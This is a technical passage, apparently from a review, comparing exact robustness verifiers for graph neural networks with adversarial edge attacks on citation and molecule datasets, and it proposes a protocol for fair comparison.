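More than half the nodes withstand any number of deletions, but this is limited evidence that the model is robust. The verifiers treat each citation as a one-way edge, and papers in Cora have only two incoming edges on average. A paper with no incoming edges counts as robust whatever the model, because there is nothing to delete. An attacker who could insert edges might still change its prediction easily.

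The number of vulnerable cases a verifier finds also depends on how many rival classes it checks. SCIP-MPNN, and GNNEV when Liu and colleagues compared the two, checked for attacks toward only one other class, chosen by its index. In Cora, every node has six rival classes. For the four-layer sum model, Roblight found 1,680 vulnerable cases across the four budgets when Lu and colleagues checked one rival class, and 4,002 when they checked all six. The single-class test therefore missed more than half of the vulnerable cases, even though each answer was exact.

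In SCIP-MPNN's results for two-layer models, 82% of the nodes on Cora and 88% on CiteSeer were robust. These figures are exact for only one rival class, and the share of nodes that are robust against all rival classes may be much lower.

### Insertions and other gaps in coverage

None of the three teams checked all possible edge insertions for node classification. Cora has about 7.3 million ordered pairs of papers without an edge, and each would add a yes-or-no variable. Liu and colleagues picked one random absent edge per node. GNNEV then solved every case on Cora, but the attacker could choose from only about one in 2,700 of the possible insertions. A node that is robust to the sampled insertions could easily be vulnerable to others. On CiteSeer, 152 cases remained unsolved even with this small sample, when the budget was ten and the model took the maximum over neighbours.

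Verifiers can handle insertions when the whole graph is very small. Molecules in MUTAG have 18 atoms on average, so there are only about 150 pairs of atoms to consider. The tests on MUTAG allowed both insertions and deletions, with budgets of up to five. Roblight solved all 1,128 cases for the sum model, in 0.14 seconds on average, while SCIP-MPNN solved 478. On ENZYMES, whose graphs have 33 nodes on average, Roblight solved 94% and SCIP-MPNN 19%. These tests also checked only one rival class, which is enough for a complete answer on MUTAG because it has only two classes.

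Another gap is that the verifiers are tested on GraphSAGE, whereas most attack papers use a GCN. Hojny and colleagues point out that the two-step neighbourhood they encode for a two-layer GraphSAGE model would be too small for a two-layer GCN, because edges just outside it affect the degrees of nodes inside.

Size also limits exact verification. Lu and colleagues know of no exact results for models with more than four layers or more than 32 hidden values per layer. GNNEV ran on two fraud-detection networks, from Amazon and Yelp, with about 12,000 and 46,000 nodes. But Liu and colleagues tested only 1,000 nodes from each, all correctly classified and with at most 200 other nodes within three steps. The sample therefore excluded the nodes with the largest neighborhoods, which are the hardest to verify.

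GNNEV can also check changes to node features. In one test, which resembles something a fraudster might do, Liu and colleagues let the length of a username on Amazon vary between 1 and 10. GNNEV found a successful attack on 29.1% of the nodes for the mean model.

A proof of robustness depends on the software being correct. For several graphs, the commercial solver Gurobi reported that no attack existed, although another solver, SCIP, had found one. Hojny and colleagues reported the bug and left out every graph on which the solvers disagreed. A wrong proof is much harder to notice than a false attack, which a single run of the model would expose. Liu and colleagues mention that solvers like the one in GNNEV can produce a record of the proof for separate checking, which Roblight can't do.

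### How many vulnerable nodes do attacks miss?

Running an exact verifier and an attack on the same model and threat set would make it easy to count the vulnerable nodes that the attack failed to flip. Hojny and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues compared their verifiers only with other verifiers. They did not run Nettack, Metattack or PR-BCD on their models, so their results don't show how many vulnerable nodes these attacks miss.

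Comparing Nettack with Greedy Brute Force gives a minimum for the number of vulnerable nodes Nettack missed, since every node that only Greedy Brute Force flips is vulnerable.

Roblight's first step is effectively a simple attack that makes a few deletions and runs the real model. Lu and colleagues found that this step quickly exposes most vulnerable nodes. On Cora, with the sum model and a budget of ten, Roblight took an average of 0.06 seconds for a vulnerable node and 1.02 seconds for a robust one. Successful deletions therefore seem easy to find on these small models, and a good attack might miss few vulnerable nodes. This may not hold for insertions, where the attacker has far more options and Roblight has no results for node classification.

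A comparison with Metattack would need a different kind of verifier, because all three programs assume fixed weights.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A test that measures what an attack misses could follow these steps:

1. Save one trained model and use the same weights for every program.
2. Fix the list of nodes in advance, either all of them or a random sample, and record which ones the model classified correctly.
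3. Write down the threat set: directed or undirected edges, insertions or deletions, which pairs the attacker may flip, the limits per node, and whether the budget counts flips or matrix entries.
4. Check all rival classes, and decide how to treat ties. GNNEV counts a tie as a successful attack and Roblight doesn't.
5. Run each attack directly on the saved model. If the attack uses a surrogate, test its changes on the saved model before counting them.
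6. Run the verifier with a stated time limit, and count every timeout as undecided.
7. Rerun the model on every graph that an attack or the verifier returns, and check that the graph obeys the rules.

For a single flip, exhaustive search can replace the verifier, which avoids timeouts and works for a GCN or a defended model.

Suppose such a test on 1,000 nodes gave the following results.

| Verifier's result | Nodes | Flipped by the attack | Not flipped |
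|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| Robust | 550 | 0 | 550 |
| Timeout | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The attack missed at least 60 vulnerable nodes, or 100 if all 40 undecided nodes are vulnerable too. It flipped 350 nodes, so it found between 78% and 85% of the vulnerable ones.

Dropping the timeouts would give 340 out of 400, or 85%, the most favourable figure for the attack. Attacks may well fail most often on the undecided nodes, so leaving them out could hide the weakness the test is meant to measure.

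The same table can be used to assess a certificate. If a certificate covers 450 of the 550 nodes verified as robust, it misses at least 100 robust nodes because it is loose.

### Published numbers that don't belong together

Few published results satisfy these conditions, even when they concern the same graph. Ngo and colleagues found that a single edge flip by PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 32.1% of targets on Cora. Roblight's exact result is that 21.4% of Cora nodes are vulnerable to one flip. An attack cannot succeed on more nodes than are vulnerable, so the two percentages must measure different things.

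| Result | Model | Allowed changes | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD, 32.1% misclassified (Ngo and colleagues) | GCN | One insertion or deletion | 50 correctly classified targets per run, mostly extreme in degree or margin |
| Roblight, 21.4% vulnerable (Lu and colleagues) | Four-layer GraphSAGE | One deletion of a directed edge | All 2,708 |
| Nettack, 99% misclassified (Zügner and colleagues) | GCN, retrained after the attack | Edges and words, up to the degree plus two | 40 targets per split |
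| ReLU relaxation, 54% robust (Zügner and Günnemann) | GCN with fixed weights | 12 words | All nodes |

The last two results, both from Cora-ML, look even more contradictory, but both can be right because Nettack could change edges and the certificate covers only word changes. If they described the same test, at least 53% of the nodes would be both misclassified after an attack and provably safe from it.

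Verifier results can conflict in the same way. SCIP-MPNN found 82% of Cora's nodes robust to ten deletions, while Roblight found about 54% for its sum model. SCIP-MPNN's model had two layers and Roblight's had four, but SCIP-MPNN also had a limit per node and checked one rival class instead of six. We therefore can't conclude from these two numbers that deeper models are less robust.

Even results from the same model can be hard to combine. Certificates based on smoothing or on splitting the graph apply to a majority vote over the GNN's predictions, so an exact result for the GNN itself can't show how loose they are. Measuring that would require verifying the whole vote, which could mean encoding hundreds of copies of the network at once.

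### Choosing a tool

The right method depends on the question as well as on the size of the graph. A successful attack is enough to show that a model has a weakness. A guarantee for a particular prediction requires a certificate or a verifier, and so does an estimate of how many vulnerable nodes the attacks have missed.

| Setting | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One flip at the target, thousands of nodes, any model | Exhaustive search |
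| Several deletions, thousands of nodes, GraphSAGE with up to four layers | Roblight |
| Changes to node features as well as deletions, a small GraphSAGE model | GNNEV |
| Insertions and deletions in graphs with tens of nodes | Roblight |
| Outgoing edges with per-node limits, a model based on PageRank | The exact method of Bojchevski and Günnemann |
| Several insertions, thousands of nodes, a GCN or a defended model | Several attacks, plus a certificate if one covers the model |
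| Millions of nodes | PR-BCD to find weaknesses, a voting scheme for guarantees |
| Changes to the training graph | Poisoning attacks with retraining, and voting over separately trained models |

A verifier can also run after faster methods, on only the nodes they leave undecided. In the earlier example, attacks and a certificate left 230 of 1,000 nodes undecided. With a limit of five minutes per node, verifying those 230 takes at most about 19 hours on one processor core, compared with up to about 83 hours for all 1,000.
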